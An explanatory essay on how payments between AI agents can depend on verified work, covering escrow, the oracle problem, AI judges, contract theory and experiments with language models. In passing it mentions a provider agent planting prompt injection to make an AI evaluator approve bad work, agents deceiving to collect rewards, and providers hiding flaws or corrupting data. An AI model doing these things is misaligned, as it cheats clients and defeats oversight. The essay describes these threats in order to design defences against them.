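# Verifying what an AI agent actually did before paying it

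## Why a payment contract between AI agents needs someone to report what happened

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps with little human direction. It can search the web, write and run code, operate other software and, if its owner allows, spend money. Some agents now pay other agents for services. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where agents hire one another and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026).

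One AI agent hires another by sending out a task description and a price. The other agent accepts, does the work, sends back a result and gets paid. The client is the agent that orders and pays for the work, or the person or company that owns that agent. The provider is the agent that does the work. Many arrangements add an evaluator, who decides for the purpose of payment whether the provider did the job. The evaluator can be a person, a company, a third AI agent or the client.

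The jobs that agents might pay each other to do vary widely. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine a robot that pays a second robot for the time and energy it spends on a nearby errand, while the second robot pays an online agent for advice on whether the price is fair. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, expects agents to pay a tenth of a cent for a single answer from a model. Having a human check that answer would cost far more than the answer itself. Larger payments can also go unchecked. *RAILS* (2026) describes a procurement agent that reads a specification, decides that a $40,000 part qualifies and releases the money before anything has tested that decision.

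### Why neither side can safely go first

For example, a client's agent might offer $100 for correct subject labels on 10,000 customer messages. Correct labels are worth $110 to the client, and honest work costs the provider $60. The provider could instead take a shortcut, such as running a small, cheap model once over the whole batch, which would cost $10 and get 2,000 of the labels wrong. Either way, the client gets back a file that looks complete, with a label in each of its 10,000 rows.

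When both sides keep their word, the provider earns $40 and the client gains $10, so the deal creates $50 of value. The difficulty is getting both to do so.

If the client pays first, the provider has $100 whatever it does next. It keeps $40 if it does the work honestly, $90 if it takes the shortcut, and all $100 if it sends nothing. Agents do pay one another this way. *TessPay* (2026) describes payment before the work as a weakness of existing infrastructure, which relies on the assumption that the paid agent will then do the work.

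If the client instead pays afterwards, it already has the file, so paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. The provider has spent its $60 and cannot get it back. A provider that foresees this will turn the job down, or do only $10 worth of work to limit its loss.

People in business face the same problem but can mostly manage it, because they want repeat business, care about their reputations and can sue. Those protections are weaker between AI agents. Two agents may deal with each other only once, under names that are free to create, and suing over a $100 payment costs more than the payment is worth.

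The usual fix is escrow, where the client gives the $100 to a third party or a program that holds it until a stated condition is met. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes both direct payment and escrow in use among agents. The client's money either goes straight to the provider in a single transaction or goes into a shared escrow account, which later sends it to the provider after deducting fees for the platform and the evaluator.

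Escrow turns the bargain into an outcome-conditional contract, in which payments depend on what someone reports to have happened. The provider can't take the money without doing the work, and the client can't keep both the money and the labels. This works only if whoever holds the $100 can find out whether the labels are correct.

### What the parties know and what they can prove

Suppose the client's agent carefully relabels 50 random records from the delivered file and finds ten mistakes. The client then has good reason to think that about a fifth of the file is wrong. The provider, which took the shortcut, knows this too, so the two parties privately agree about what happened.

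The escrow program receives a message from the client that the labels are bad and a message from the provider that they are good. It would receive the same two messages if the provider had done honest work and the client wanted free labels, so it can't use them to determine whether the labels are bad.

Economists call a fact observable if the parties to a contract can see it, and verifiable if someone can prove it to the third party or program that enforces the contract. *Smart Contracts* (Szabo, 1996) applies this distinction to digital agreements. There, observability means that the parties can watch each other's performance or prove their own to each other. Verifiability means that a party can prove performance or breach to an arbitrator, or that the arbitrator can find out by other means. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a coal mine and its customer,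 who both know the mine's costs but, at first sight, still cannot base a payment on them unless the costs are verifiable.

Whether a fact is verifiable depends on who enforces the contract. A court can hear witnesses, order a party to hand over its files and appoint an expert to relabel a sample. A simple escrow program can do none of this, though it can instantly confirm that a digital signature is genuine or that a sum adds up. The program therefore cannot verify some facts that a court could.

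How hard the work is to check also depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) places mathematical proofs and formally verified code at the easy end, where a machine can check them, and open-ended research at the hard end, where a client needs either a provider it trusts or expensive oversight. The labelling job is somewhere between the two, because each label is easy enough to check but there are 10,000 of them.

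Sometimes a fact is not even observable. If the client never takes its sample of 50, it may not learn about the 2,000 errors until a system that relies on the labels malfunctions.

### From action to payment

Payment comes after five other steps: action, outcome, record, report and verdict. In the labelling job, the action is whatever the provider's software does with the messages. The outcome is a set of labels with some true accuracy. The record is what others can inspect afterwards, namely the file and perhaps some logs. The report is somebody's statement about the work, such as that the labels are correct. The verdict is the yes or no reached by applying the contract's rules to the report, and it determines payment. Every step can fail, and the kinds of failure differ.

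Because of luck, the outcome can be a poor guide to what a provider did. An honest provider may do $60 of work and still return poor labels because the instructions were vague or the records were damaged, while a provider that takes a shortcut may do well on an unusually easy batch. A contract that pays on outcomes will therefore sometimes penalize a provider that did the work.

The record contains much less information than the outcome itself. A log can show that the provider's software ran for three hours and wrote 10,000 rows without showing whether row 6,214 is right. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues call for ledgers that keep a tamper-proof record of everything agents do. Such a ledger prevents anyone from changing an entry later, which is valuable in a dispute, but it also preserves entries that were false from the start. The delegation paper describes worse cases,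 in which a provider can return subtly corrupted data, or complete the task properly and hide a flaw in the result for later use. If the provider has passed part of the job to a subcontractor, the client has no direct dealings with that subcontractor and has to rely partly on attestations, which are signed statements that a given event occurred or a given program ran. The provider collects these and hands them over with the finished work.

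Both parties have a reason to misreport the work. The provider wants its $100, and the client can save $100 by complaining about labels that are in fact good. Tomašev and colleagues also list the case of a client that reports failures that never happened in order to ruin a competitor's reputation. An evaluator with no stake in the job has neither party's motive to lie, but the provider can try to bribe it. A provider that takes the shortcut and buys a false approval for less than $50 still earns more than an honest one. The least that someone must spend to obtain a false report is called the cost of corruption, and for this job it must be at least $50 to remove the gain from cheating. If the evaluator is an AI model, the provider may not need a bribe. It can plant text in its work that the model takes as an instruction to approve, a technique called prompt injection. Evaluators also make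 honest mistakes.

The contract then needs a rule for turning the report into a verdict. If an evaluator finds 97% of the labels correct and the contract asks for "correct labels", the verdict could go either way unless the parties agreed on a threshold beforehand. Any rule will sometimes approve bad work (false acceptance) and sometimes refuse good work (false rejection). *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payment and task systems for agents, treats protection against each error as a separate requirement. A system can be strict about bad work and still leave an honest provider with no affordable way to get good work accepted in time.

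Even a correct verdict may not determine whether an agent is paid. Sun and colleagues point out that a system can record proof of acceptance or failure without the payment program ever checking it. They ask for a payment step that checks this evidence and confirms that it concerns the same task and piece of work as the payment.

### The oracle problem

Many of these schemes put the escrow into a smart contract, a program that holds and moves money by fixed rules. The program runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner can rewrite it. In 1996, Szabo described a smart contract as "a set of promises, specified in digital form", together with the procedures for carrying them out, and added that the name did not imply artificial intelligence. He called the vending machine its ancestor, since it takes coins and dispenses change and a product according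 to the displayed price.

The vending machine is a helpful comparison because almost everything it has to check happens inside it. It can test the coin and release the can, but it cannot check whether the drink has gone flat.

A smart contract is in the same position, for a technical reason. The computers that maintain the blockchain each rerun the program and must get the same result. If the program could fetch a web page, different computers might get different answers, so it can use only data already on the chain, such as balances, signatures and the contents of earlier transactions. Anything else has to come in through an oracle, which is any source that supplies a smart contract with facts from outside its blockchain. Examples include a price feed and an evaluator who signs a message saying "approved".

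In the labelling job, the client locks $100 in such a contract. The provider takes the shortcut and delivers its file. The evaluator glances at it, sees 10,000 filled rows and signs an approval. The program checks that the signature belongs to the evaluator named in the contract and that the job number matches, then transfers the $100. Every instruction ran as its programmer intended, but the client has paid full price for a file with 2,000 wrong labels. The transfer is final unless the contract includes a way to contest it. The blockchain guarantees that the program follows its rules but not that the oracle's report is true, which is known as the oracle problem.

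Some jobs can be paid for without an evaluator. Xu describes an agent that hires another to perform a computation. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof of completion, and the contract checks the proof itself and pays. This works when the proof establishes what the client wants. If the contract only requires proof that a program ran on all 10,000 messages, it would pay even if that program were the small, cheap model.

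Sun and colleagues examined 12 systems and standards for agent tasks and found that none fully protects against accepting bad work. Seven protect against only part of the problem or require extra conditions, such as trust in a particular party. The other five don't establish this protection at all, though some of them are payment protocols that weren't designed to check the work. None of the 12 fully guarantees that a provider who does good work can get it accepted, either.

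### What Google DeepMind researchers propose

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper by a group of researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, suggests using smart contracts to enforce outcomes in economies of AI agents, with automatic verification of what the agents did. It warns that objectives may be ambiguous and that advanced agents may deceive to collect a reward without doing what the reward was for. Because agents act too fast for people to follow, Tomašev and colleagues want AI systems to serve as preliminary judges. Automated overseers would flag suspicious activity, a second automated layer could freeze a transaction while it gathered evidence, and human experts would take only the hardest or most important cases.

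In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) worry that very general capabilities might first appear in a network of cooperating agents rather than in a single system, and they want the market connecting those agents to act as a safeguard. Where possible, smart contracts would check that a task is complete and that the provider respected its limits, such as a cap on computing power or a ban on certain data. If the check failed, the contract would withhold payment and call in human or automated oversight.

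The words "where possible" matter because, as the paper acknowledges, an ordinary smart contract cannot assess the meaning of complex work. The paper says complex tasks would therefore probably need an "AI judge" to act as the oracle. The judge would receive the work and the contract's terms and return a pass or a fail, which would determine whether the contract paid. A footnote adds that such judges would need robust protection against manipulation, and should come from independent bodies and undergo strict performance tests.

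When a judge decides whether the work passes, the contract pays for a pass, and the accuracy of the labels affects payment only as far as it affects the judge's decision. The judge would have to spend about $60 to relabel all 10,000 messages as carefully as an honest provider, but the whole deal creates only $50 of value. The judge could save money by running a small, cheap model over the file instead. But if the provider used that same model for its shortcut, the judge will tend to agree with the provider's mistakes.

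## What contracts achieve when every action is visible

If the escrow program in the labelling job could detect exactly which software the provider ran on each message, the client would no longer need a judge. The contract could pay $100 for the job and take back $60 if the provider used the small, cheap model. The provider would make a $40 profit from honest work and only $30 from the shortcut, so it would do the work properly.

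Economists and machine-learning researchers have studied contracts under roughly this assumption. Their results are the best case for contracting between AI agents.

### A fine that makes cooperation pay

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds contracts to games played by reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract, which any other agent can veto. If none does, the contract moves reward between the agents as they play, depending on the state of the game and their actions. These transfers are zero-sum, so the others receive whatever reward one agent gives up. After a veto, the agents play the original game.

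Christoffersen and colleagues illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table below shows what the first and second agent earn, using the point values from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments with language models discussed later in this section.

| Without a contract | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
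|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns an agent one point more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Both agents therefore defect and get 1 point each, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

Now suppose both sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5 points.

| With a fine of 1.5 | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
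|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| First agent defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns half a point more than defecting, whatever the other agent does, so game theorists would call it the dominant choice. If both agents defect, the two fines cancel out. Any fine above 1 point would also make cooperation dominant. Neither agent has a reason to defect once the contract is in force, so neither ever pays the fine.

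### Why the best outcome follows

The paper's main result, Theorem 3.1, extends this from one small game to a very large class of them. A Markov game moves through a series of states, and each new state depends on the last one and on what everybody did in it. Write Rᵢ(s, a) for the reward that agent i gets when the agents take actions a in state s. A contract θ changes this reward to

Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a), where Σᵢ θᵢ(s, a) = 0.

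The theorem concerns subgame-perfect equilibria. These are sets of strategies in which no agent could gain by changing its own strategy, at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. If the agents can observe the game fully and have a rich enough choice of contracts, then every such equilibrium σ of the game with contracts satisfies

Σᵢ Vᵢ(σ) = max Σᵢ Vᵢ(π),

where Vᵢ is agent i's total expected reward and the maximum covers every way π in which the agents could behave. In words, selfish agents who can sign contracts end up with the highest total reward that the game allows.

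Suppose agent i expects to earn dᵢ without a contract. When its reply decides whether the contract takes effect, agent i will accept a contract that gives it more than dᵢ and veto one that gives it less. The proposer therefore has to leave each other agent i about dᵢ and can keep the rest, so it wants the agents' total earnings to be as large as possible.

The proposer can also write a contract that requires the behaviour with the highest total and fines anyone who departs from it more than they could gain by doing so. Fixed payments then bring each other agent's payoff down to just above dᵢ. The proposer could therefore gain by switching to this contract from any outcome with a lower total, so no such outcome can be an equilibrium.

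In the prisoner's dilemma above, each agent gets 1 point without a contract, and the best total is 4. The proposer can combine the fine of 1.5 with a fixed payment of 0.9 from the other agent. Both then cooperate, and the proposer ends up with 2.9 points and the other agent with 1.1, which is more than the 1 point it would get by refusing.

The contract doesn't have to list every state and action. Christoffersen and colleagues require only "detectable deviations", meaning that if an agent departs from the best joint behaviour, something the contract can depend on must change, so that a fine can be tied to it. In the labelling job, this condition fails if a careful run and a run of the cheap model leave the contract with the same evidence, such as a file with 10,000 filled rows.

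*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of this work, also proves that a richer choice of contracts still leads to higher total reward when agents see only part of the game. This result is weaker because it doesn't guarantee that the agents reach the best outcome.

Theorem 3.1 covers the total gain but not how the parties divide it. The party that proposes the contract takes essentially all of it. In the labelling job, a client that writes the contract can set the price just above the provider's $60 cost, while a provider that writes it can charge just under the $110 that the labels are worth to the client. The labels get done under either contract, but an agent's income would depend heavily on whether it made the offer.

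### Teaching agents to use contracts

The theorem describes perfectly rational agents. Reinforcement-learning agents start training without knowing how to play, which makes contracts hard to learn. An agent that signs a good contract early in training hasn't yet learned how to act under it, so it may incur fines, conclude that signing is a mistake and veto contracts from then on.

Christoffersen and colleagues deal with this through a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). The agents first practise the game under many different contracts, so they know what each contract would lead to before they learn which ones to propose and accept.

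The experiments covered five games, with groups of two, four and eight agents. Two of the games, the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game in which agents decide whether to pay into a shared pot, consist of a single move. The other three run over many steps and simulate traffic, pollution management and, in Harvest, the use of a common resource. The results broadly supported the theory, with exceptions in the public goods game and in Harvest with two agents.

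The agents had little room to get the terms wrong, however. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents in this line of work bargain only over a number in a contract whose form is already fixed. The researchers had decided which behaviour the contract would punish, and the agents negotiated the size of the penalty. Finding good terms is a separate research problem. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a search program to look for contracts that are both feasible and effective, and reports significantly better coordination in social dilemmas.

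### When each side makes its own promises

Theorem 3.1 allows only one agent to propose. Economists had already studied what happens when everyone can make promises, and found much less reason for optimism.

In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, final version 2005), Jackson and Wilkie let all players announce binding offers before a game starts. A typical offer is "if you do this, I will pay you that", and it takes effect without the recipient's agreement. Everyone knows all the payoffs, and making an offer costs nothing. Jackson and Wilkie prove that the players often don't reach the best outcome even under these conditions, although many economists, following Ronald Coase's 1960 work, would expect them to reach it by paying each other.

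Their example is another prisoner's dilemma, in which two players can each contribute to a public good at a cost of 5. If both contribute, each comes out 2 ahead. If neither does, both get 0. If only one does, the contributor loses 1 and the other gains 4.

Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2.1 for contributing. Contributing is then the better choice for both, and the payments cancel out, leaving each player with 2. These promises appear to solve the problem.

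But the first player can do better by changing its offer. It promises to pay the second player 1.1 for contributing alone, and to pay 5 if it contributes itself. The second promise makes it clear that the first player won't contribute. The second player's best response is then to contribute alone, which leaves it with 0.1 instead of 0. The first player gets 4 and pays 1.1, so it ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, but the players' combined payoff falls from 4 to 3.

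Jackson and Wilkie identify this general difficulty. Players use side payments to change the game in their own favour, and what suits one player often isn't best for the group. In some games, allowing such offers even destroys good equilibria that existed before. Jackson and Wilkie's results are more favourable with three or more players.

The rules for making a deal therefore matter, even if nobody hides anything and every promise is binding. The veto in *Get It in Writing* helps because the agents sign one set of terms or none, and nobody can add a promise afterwards. Taking turns may also help, since according to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, alternating offers between two players support more efficient outcomes, of a certain type, than simultaneous offers do. A marketplace that lets AI agents publish binding offers on their own could do worse than one that makes both sides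 sign the same document.

### Contracts between language models

The agents that now hire each other mostly run on language models, which nobody has trained on these games. Tewolde and colleagues tested whether such models can propose, choose and follow contracts, and compared contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation.

Six models took part: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Each had instructions to maximize its own points. The models played four dilemmas, and every combination of models met three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

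One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players each decided whether to pay into a pot that the game multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. In the trust game, one player chose whether to invest more money with a second player, who chose whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each picked a price from $2 to $5, and the lower-priced seller gained at the other's expense. Each seller is always tempted to undercut the other by a dollar, so two rational sellers end up at $2.

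Each dilemma came in several versions. Under repetition, the same players met repeatedly. Under reputation, players changed partners each round but could see a new partner's record and, in a fuller version, the records of that partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, players could delegate their move to a mediator. Everyone knew the mediator's plan, and the mediator could cooperate only if all the players had delegated.

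Each model proposed a contract that attached a payment or a fine to each action. The models then voted for all the contracts they approved of. The one with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random, but it took effect only if every player signed it.

The scores below run from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
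|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any mechanism, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Contracts had the highest average, and most of their lead came from the public goods game, where repetition and mediation worked poorly with three players. In the trust game, contracts did slightly worse than mediation and clearly worse than repetition.

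Theory doesn't predict this ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation among rational players, if further rounds are likely enough in the repeated versions. They also show that universal defection remains an equilibrium under each of them. With contracts, for example, a player that expects somebody else to refuse loses nothing by refusing too. Theorem 3.1 rules out such equilibria, but under different rules for making the contract.

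A likely reason for the contracts' lead is that they leave the players little to work out. In a repeated game, a model has to guess how its partner will react in later rounds, but once a well-designed contract is in place, cooperating is the better choice whatever the others do. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models' reasoning was most straightforward at this stage.

The models still have to propose a good contract, but the whole group needs only one. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case, compared with 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder because the two players have different roles, and most models got the terms right only 50% to 67% of the time.

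Tewolde and colleagues also ran the stag hunt, an easier game in which cooperating is the best choice if the other player also cooperates. Contracts raised the average score from 3.67 to 4.33 points out of 5, but every other mechanism raised it further, because the weaker models, GPT-4o and the Qwen model, did badly under contracts. A contract adds terms that a model has to understand, and for a simple problem this added difficulty may outweigh the benefit.

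Average scores also don't show who paid whom, and an agent can lose money on a contract that is good for the group. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.85 points, less than the 1 point that everyone gets when all defect. The Qwen model averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 points from full cooperation. Claude's result has a very wide margin of error, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

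The last column of the table comes from a simulation. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal numbers of each model and let the more successful ones spread over 1,000 steps, as if users kept switching to whichever model earned most. Without a mechanism, outcomes worsened because the more cooperative models died out. With contracts, mediation or repetition, cooperation became almost universal.

Competition favours agents that use contracts well, but it also removes the advantage of contracts over repetition, which needs no enforcement. Contracts seem most useful when some agents are bad at the game, as would probably be the case in an open market. However, the simulation selected only among the same six models, and none of them could learn new ways to exploit a contract. How well the mechanisms would hold up against agents built to do that is still unknown.

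### Letting the models negotiate

In CoopEval, a contract is a short list of numbers. Wyse and colleagues let language models negotiate an agreement through conversation in CT-Bench, a two-player board game.

The players cross a 4×4 board of red and blue squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points, and each chip left at the end is worth 5. Players can trade chips. In another version, they promise to supply the chips for a partner's future moves and can later break the promise.

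On some boards the red player can reach the goal alone, while the blue player needs help. Suppose blue needs one red chip. Without a deal, red can finish with 70 points and blue with 0. If red gives up the chip, blue can finish with 75 points and red with 65. Red has no reason to agree, even though the total doubles from 70 to 140. If blue can commit to giving red 10 points when it reaches the goal, red gets 75 and blue 65, and both are better off than without a deal.

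Wyse and colleagues tested three kinds of contract. In the first, just described, players promise to transfer points when one of them reaches the goal. In the second, they agree which squares they will pay for on each other's behalf, and an AI model turns the agreement into code that both must approve. In the third, the agreement stays in ordinary language, and at each turn the AI model rereads the whole negotiation and decides whether the agreement covers the proposed move.

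Six models played 80 boards, each model against a copy of itself. They did poorly on the unequal boards without contracts. Contracts they negotiated themselves could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. Because no model faced a different one, the experiment can't show how a strong negotiator would treat a weak one, the pairing in which CoopEval found the most uneven results.

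### What the game does for free

CT-Bench gives an AI model a job that resembles the evaluator's, and Wyse and colleagues report that the model did it very accurately. But the model only had to interpret what the players had agreed. It never had to determine whether a player had moved onto a blue square, because the program running the game already had that information.

All this work assumes that every action is visible and every contract is enforced. CoopEval's software records whether each player cooperated and adjusts the scores accordingly. In CT-Bench's contracts over squares, chips change hands automatically, and a player that has run out of chips to hand over immediately scores 0. In Christoffersen and colleagues' model, players cannot break a contract because the transfers are part of the game's rules. Jackson and Wilkie explicitly assume that a third party, such as a court, can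 observe every action and enforce every offer.

This service is free in all of these games, whereas careful checking of the labelling job would cost about $60. The games also leave out mistakes, and the fine in the prisoner's dilemma is too small to deter defection if the referee makes many. If the referee missed half of all defections, the expected fine would drop from 1.5 points to 0.75, and both agents would go back to defecting.

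## Setting payments and deposits when reports contain errors

If the referee in the prisoner's dilemma missed half of all defections but made no other mistakes, the players could restore cooperation by raising the fine above 2 points. But evaluators also reject good work, so a harsher penalty also hurts honest providers.

Economists call it moral hazard when one party takes an action that affects another party who can't observe it. The provider's shortcut in the labelling job is an example. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) describes the same temptation for companies that sell access to language models. They can secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model, and a customer can't conclude much from one poor answer because even good models sometimes answer badly.

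The usual remedy is to pay for performance, which requires the client to have evidence of performance and to know how much money should depend on that evidence.

### Which evidence is worth paying for

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when an extra piece of evidence improves a contract. In this model, a worker privately chooses an effort level a, and the employer sees a result x that depends on both effort and luck. The employer may also see a second signal y. Holmstrom proved that using y can make both sides better off if and only if y carries information about effort that x doesn't already contain. In symbols, y is useless when the joint probability of x and y splits into

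f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a),

because effort then affects only the second factor, which doesn't involve y. This result is now known as the informativeness principle.

One of Holmstrom's examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine can also fail because of a part that the repairman doesn't look after. If the employer can find out which part failed, it can write a better contract that pays more when the failure was outside the repairman's control. In the labelling job, a second provider's results on similar messages would give the same kind of information by showing whether the batch was unusually hard.

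Holmström's Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), explains the principle with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence after high effort divided by its probability after low effort. The best contract pays a bonus when the ratio is above 1 and imposes a penalty when it is below 1. A file with 10,000 filled rows has a ratio of 1, because careful work and the shortcut both always produce such a file. Paying for filled rows therefore does not encourage careful work.

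According to Holmstrom, even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use. But the provider must not be able to fake it. A log showing three hours of computation is informative only if a provider that took a shortcut couldn't produce the same log.

### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Suppose that the evaluator rejects bad work with probability q and good work with probability f. The provider puts up a deposit of D dollars, which it gets back if the evaluator accepts the file and loses if the evaluator rejects it. A rejection then costs the provider 100 + D: the $100 price and the deposit. If the provider cares only about its average profit, it compares

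- honest work: 40 − f(100 + D)
- the shortcut: 90 − q(100 + D)

Honest work pays at least as well as the shortcut if

(q − f)(100 + D) ≥ 50.

The left side is the money at stake multiplied by how much more often the evaluator rejects bad work than good work. The $50 on the right is what the provider saves by taking the shortcut.

The provider can also turn the job down. An honest provider accepts only if it doesn't expect a loss, which requires

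f(100 + D) ≤ 40.

The two conditions pull in opposite directions, because a larger deposit helps with the first and hurts with the second. Both can hold only if 50/(q − f) is no more than 40/f, which simplifies to q ≥ 2.25f. At this price, the evaluator must therefore reject bad work at least 2.25 times as often as it rejects good work. (Also, f can't exceed 0.4, or honest work would lose money even without a deposit.)

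| Chance of rejecting bad work (q) | Chance of rejecting good work (f) | Deposit needed to deter the shortcut | Largest deposit an honest provider accepts | Does the contract work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $0 | $300 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | $25 | $300 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | $233 | $167 | No |

With the evaluator in the top row, honest work earns $30 on average and the shortcut earns nothing, so the client doesn't need a deposit. A deposit makes the contract in the middle row workable, even though the evaluator misses half of the bad files.

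Changing the deposit alone can't make the contract in the bottom row work. With a deposit of $233, the provider would lose $10 on average whether it worked honestly or not, so it would decline the job. For an honest provider just to break even, the client would have to raise the price to $110, with a deposit of about $223. The labels are worth $110 to the client, so it would come out ahead only when the evaluator wrongly rejected good work.

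Saig and colleagues prove a general version of the first condition. They treat the evaluator as a statistical test that tries to tell the expensive model's output from a cheaper model's. If b is the most that the provider could save by using a cheaper model, then the smallest sum that the client must be ready to pay for a pass is

b / (1 − (FP + FN)),

where FP is the probability that a cheaper model's output passes, and FN the probability that the expensive model's output fails. In the labelling job, FP is 1 − q, FN is f and b is $50, so the formula gives 50/(q − f), the same amount that has to be at stake above. However, the provider never puts up money in their contracts. The client would have to promise the full $333 in the bottom row, for labels worth $110. A deposit lets the provider supply part of the stake.

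In experiments, Saig and colleagues found that the cost of a contract depends more on the performance gap between the models than on the difficulty of the task. They computed contracts for two sets of programming problems, to get a provider to use the largest of three CodeLlama models. The easier set needed the more expensive contract because the smaller models did almost as well on it, so a pass was weaker evidence of which model had written the code.

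The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma with a fine of 1.5 points. If each report about a player is wrong with probability e, the expected fine is 1.5(1 − e) for a defector and 1.5e for a cooperator. The difference, 1.5(1 − 2e), must be at least the 1 point gained by defecting, so the fine sustains cooperation only if reports are wrong at most one time in six. A fine of 5 points would work with error rates up to 40%, but no fine works if reports are wrong half the time.

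Mistaken fines do less damage here than mistaken rejections do in the labelling job. Two cooperating players pay each other mistaken fines equally often, so the fines cancel out on average and neither player has a reason to leave. In the labelling job, an honest provider bears the whole cost of mistaken rejections.

### Checking some of the labels

Relabeling the whole file would cost about $60, more than the $50 of value the deal creates. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example of this problem. Good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the client, but only an inspection costing 1 can distinguish it from worthless work. The inspection uses up the entire gain, so the client might as well not hire anyone.

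The evaluator in the labelling job doesn't need to check every label. Suppose it picks ten at random and rejects the file if any is wrong. With the shortcut, a fifth of the labels are wrong, so the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Ten checks therefore catch an error with probability of about 0.89 and cost about six cents.

This test rejects good work more often when careful providers make more mistakes. If 1% of a careful provider's labels are wrong, f is about 0.10 and the contract works without a deposit. If 5% are wrong, f rises to 0.40, which is just too high for any deposit to make the contract work. The evaluator can solve this by checking 50 labels and allowing up to five mistakes. It then rejects about 95% of shortcut files and only 4% of careful ones, at a cost of 30 cents.

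A provider might also use the cheap model for only part of the file. If careful labels contain no mistakes, doing this for one message in ten would save $5 and leave 2% of the labels wrong. The ten-label test would then reject the file 18% of the time, which would cost the provider $18 on average, so this doesn't pay either.

These calculations assume that the provider can't predict which labels the evaluator will check, and that the evaluator's answers are right. If the evaluator shares the provider's mistakes, checking more labels won't help much. Sampling also works badly if a few labels matter far more than the others. If 20 of the 10,000 messages contain legal threats, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them about 90% of the time.

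### Checking some of the jobs

Some work doesn't divide into thousands of similar pieces. For example, a client can't tell whether a legal argument holds up by reading ten random sentences. The evaluator may have to inspect the whole result for such work, but it can do so for only some of the jobs.

Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) studies contracts in which only one party sees the outcome and the other can confirm it only through an expensive audit. Under fixed rules about when to audit, the best contract resembles an ordinary loan. The borrower repays a set amount, and the lender audits only if the borrower reports that it can't pay.

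Townsend then showed that random audits can do better. If a contract requires an audit every time a borrower reports a bad year, lowering the probability of an audit slightly below 1 saves money, and a borrower who has had a good year still won't risk lying. Townsend's examples include bank and tax audits, whose timing or targets are partly random.

Suppose the evaluator could inspect a whole file without error for $60, but inspected only some files. To deter the shortcut, the chance of an inspection multiplied by 100 + D, where D is the deposit in dollars, must be at least 50. Without a deposit, the evaluator has to inspect half of all files, at an average cost of $30 per job. With a deposit of $400, inspecting one file in ten is enough, and the average cost falls to $6. With a deposit of $4,900, inspecting one file in a hundred is enough, and the average cost is 60 cents.

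This still works if the inspections contain errors. Inspecting one file in ten divides both q and f by ten, so their ratio doesn't change. At that rate, an inspector that rejects 90% of the bad files it checks and 10% of the good ones would have a q of 0.09 and an f of 0.01. That would require $625 at stake, and so a deposit of $525, but an honest provider would still earn about $34 on average.

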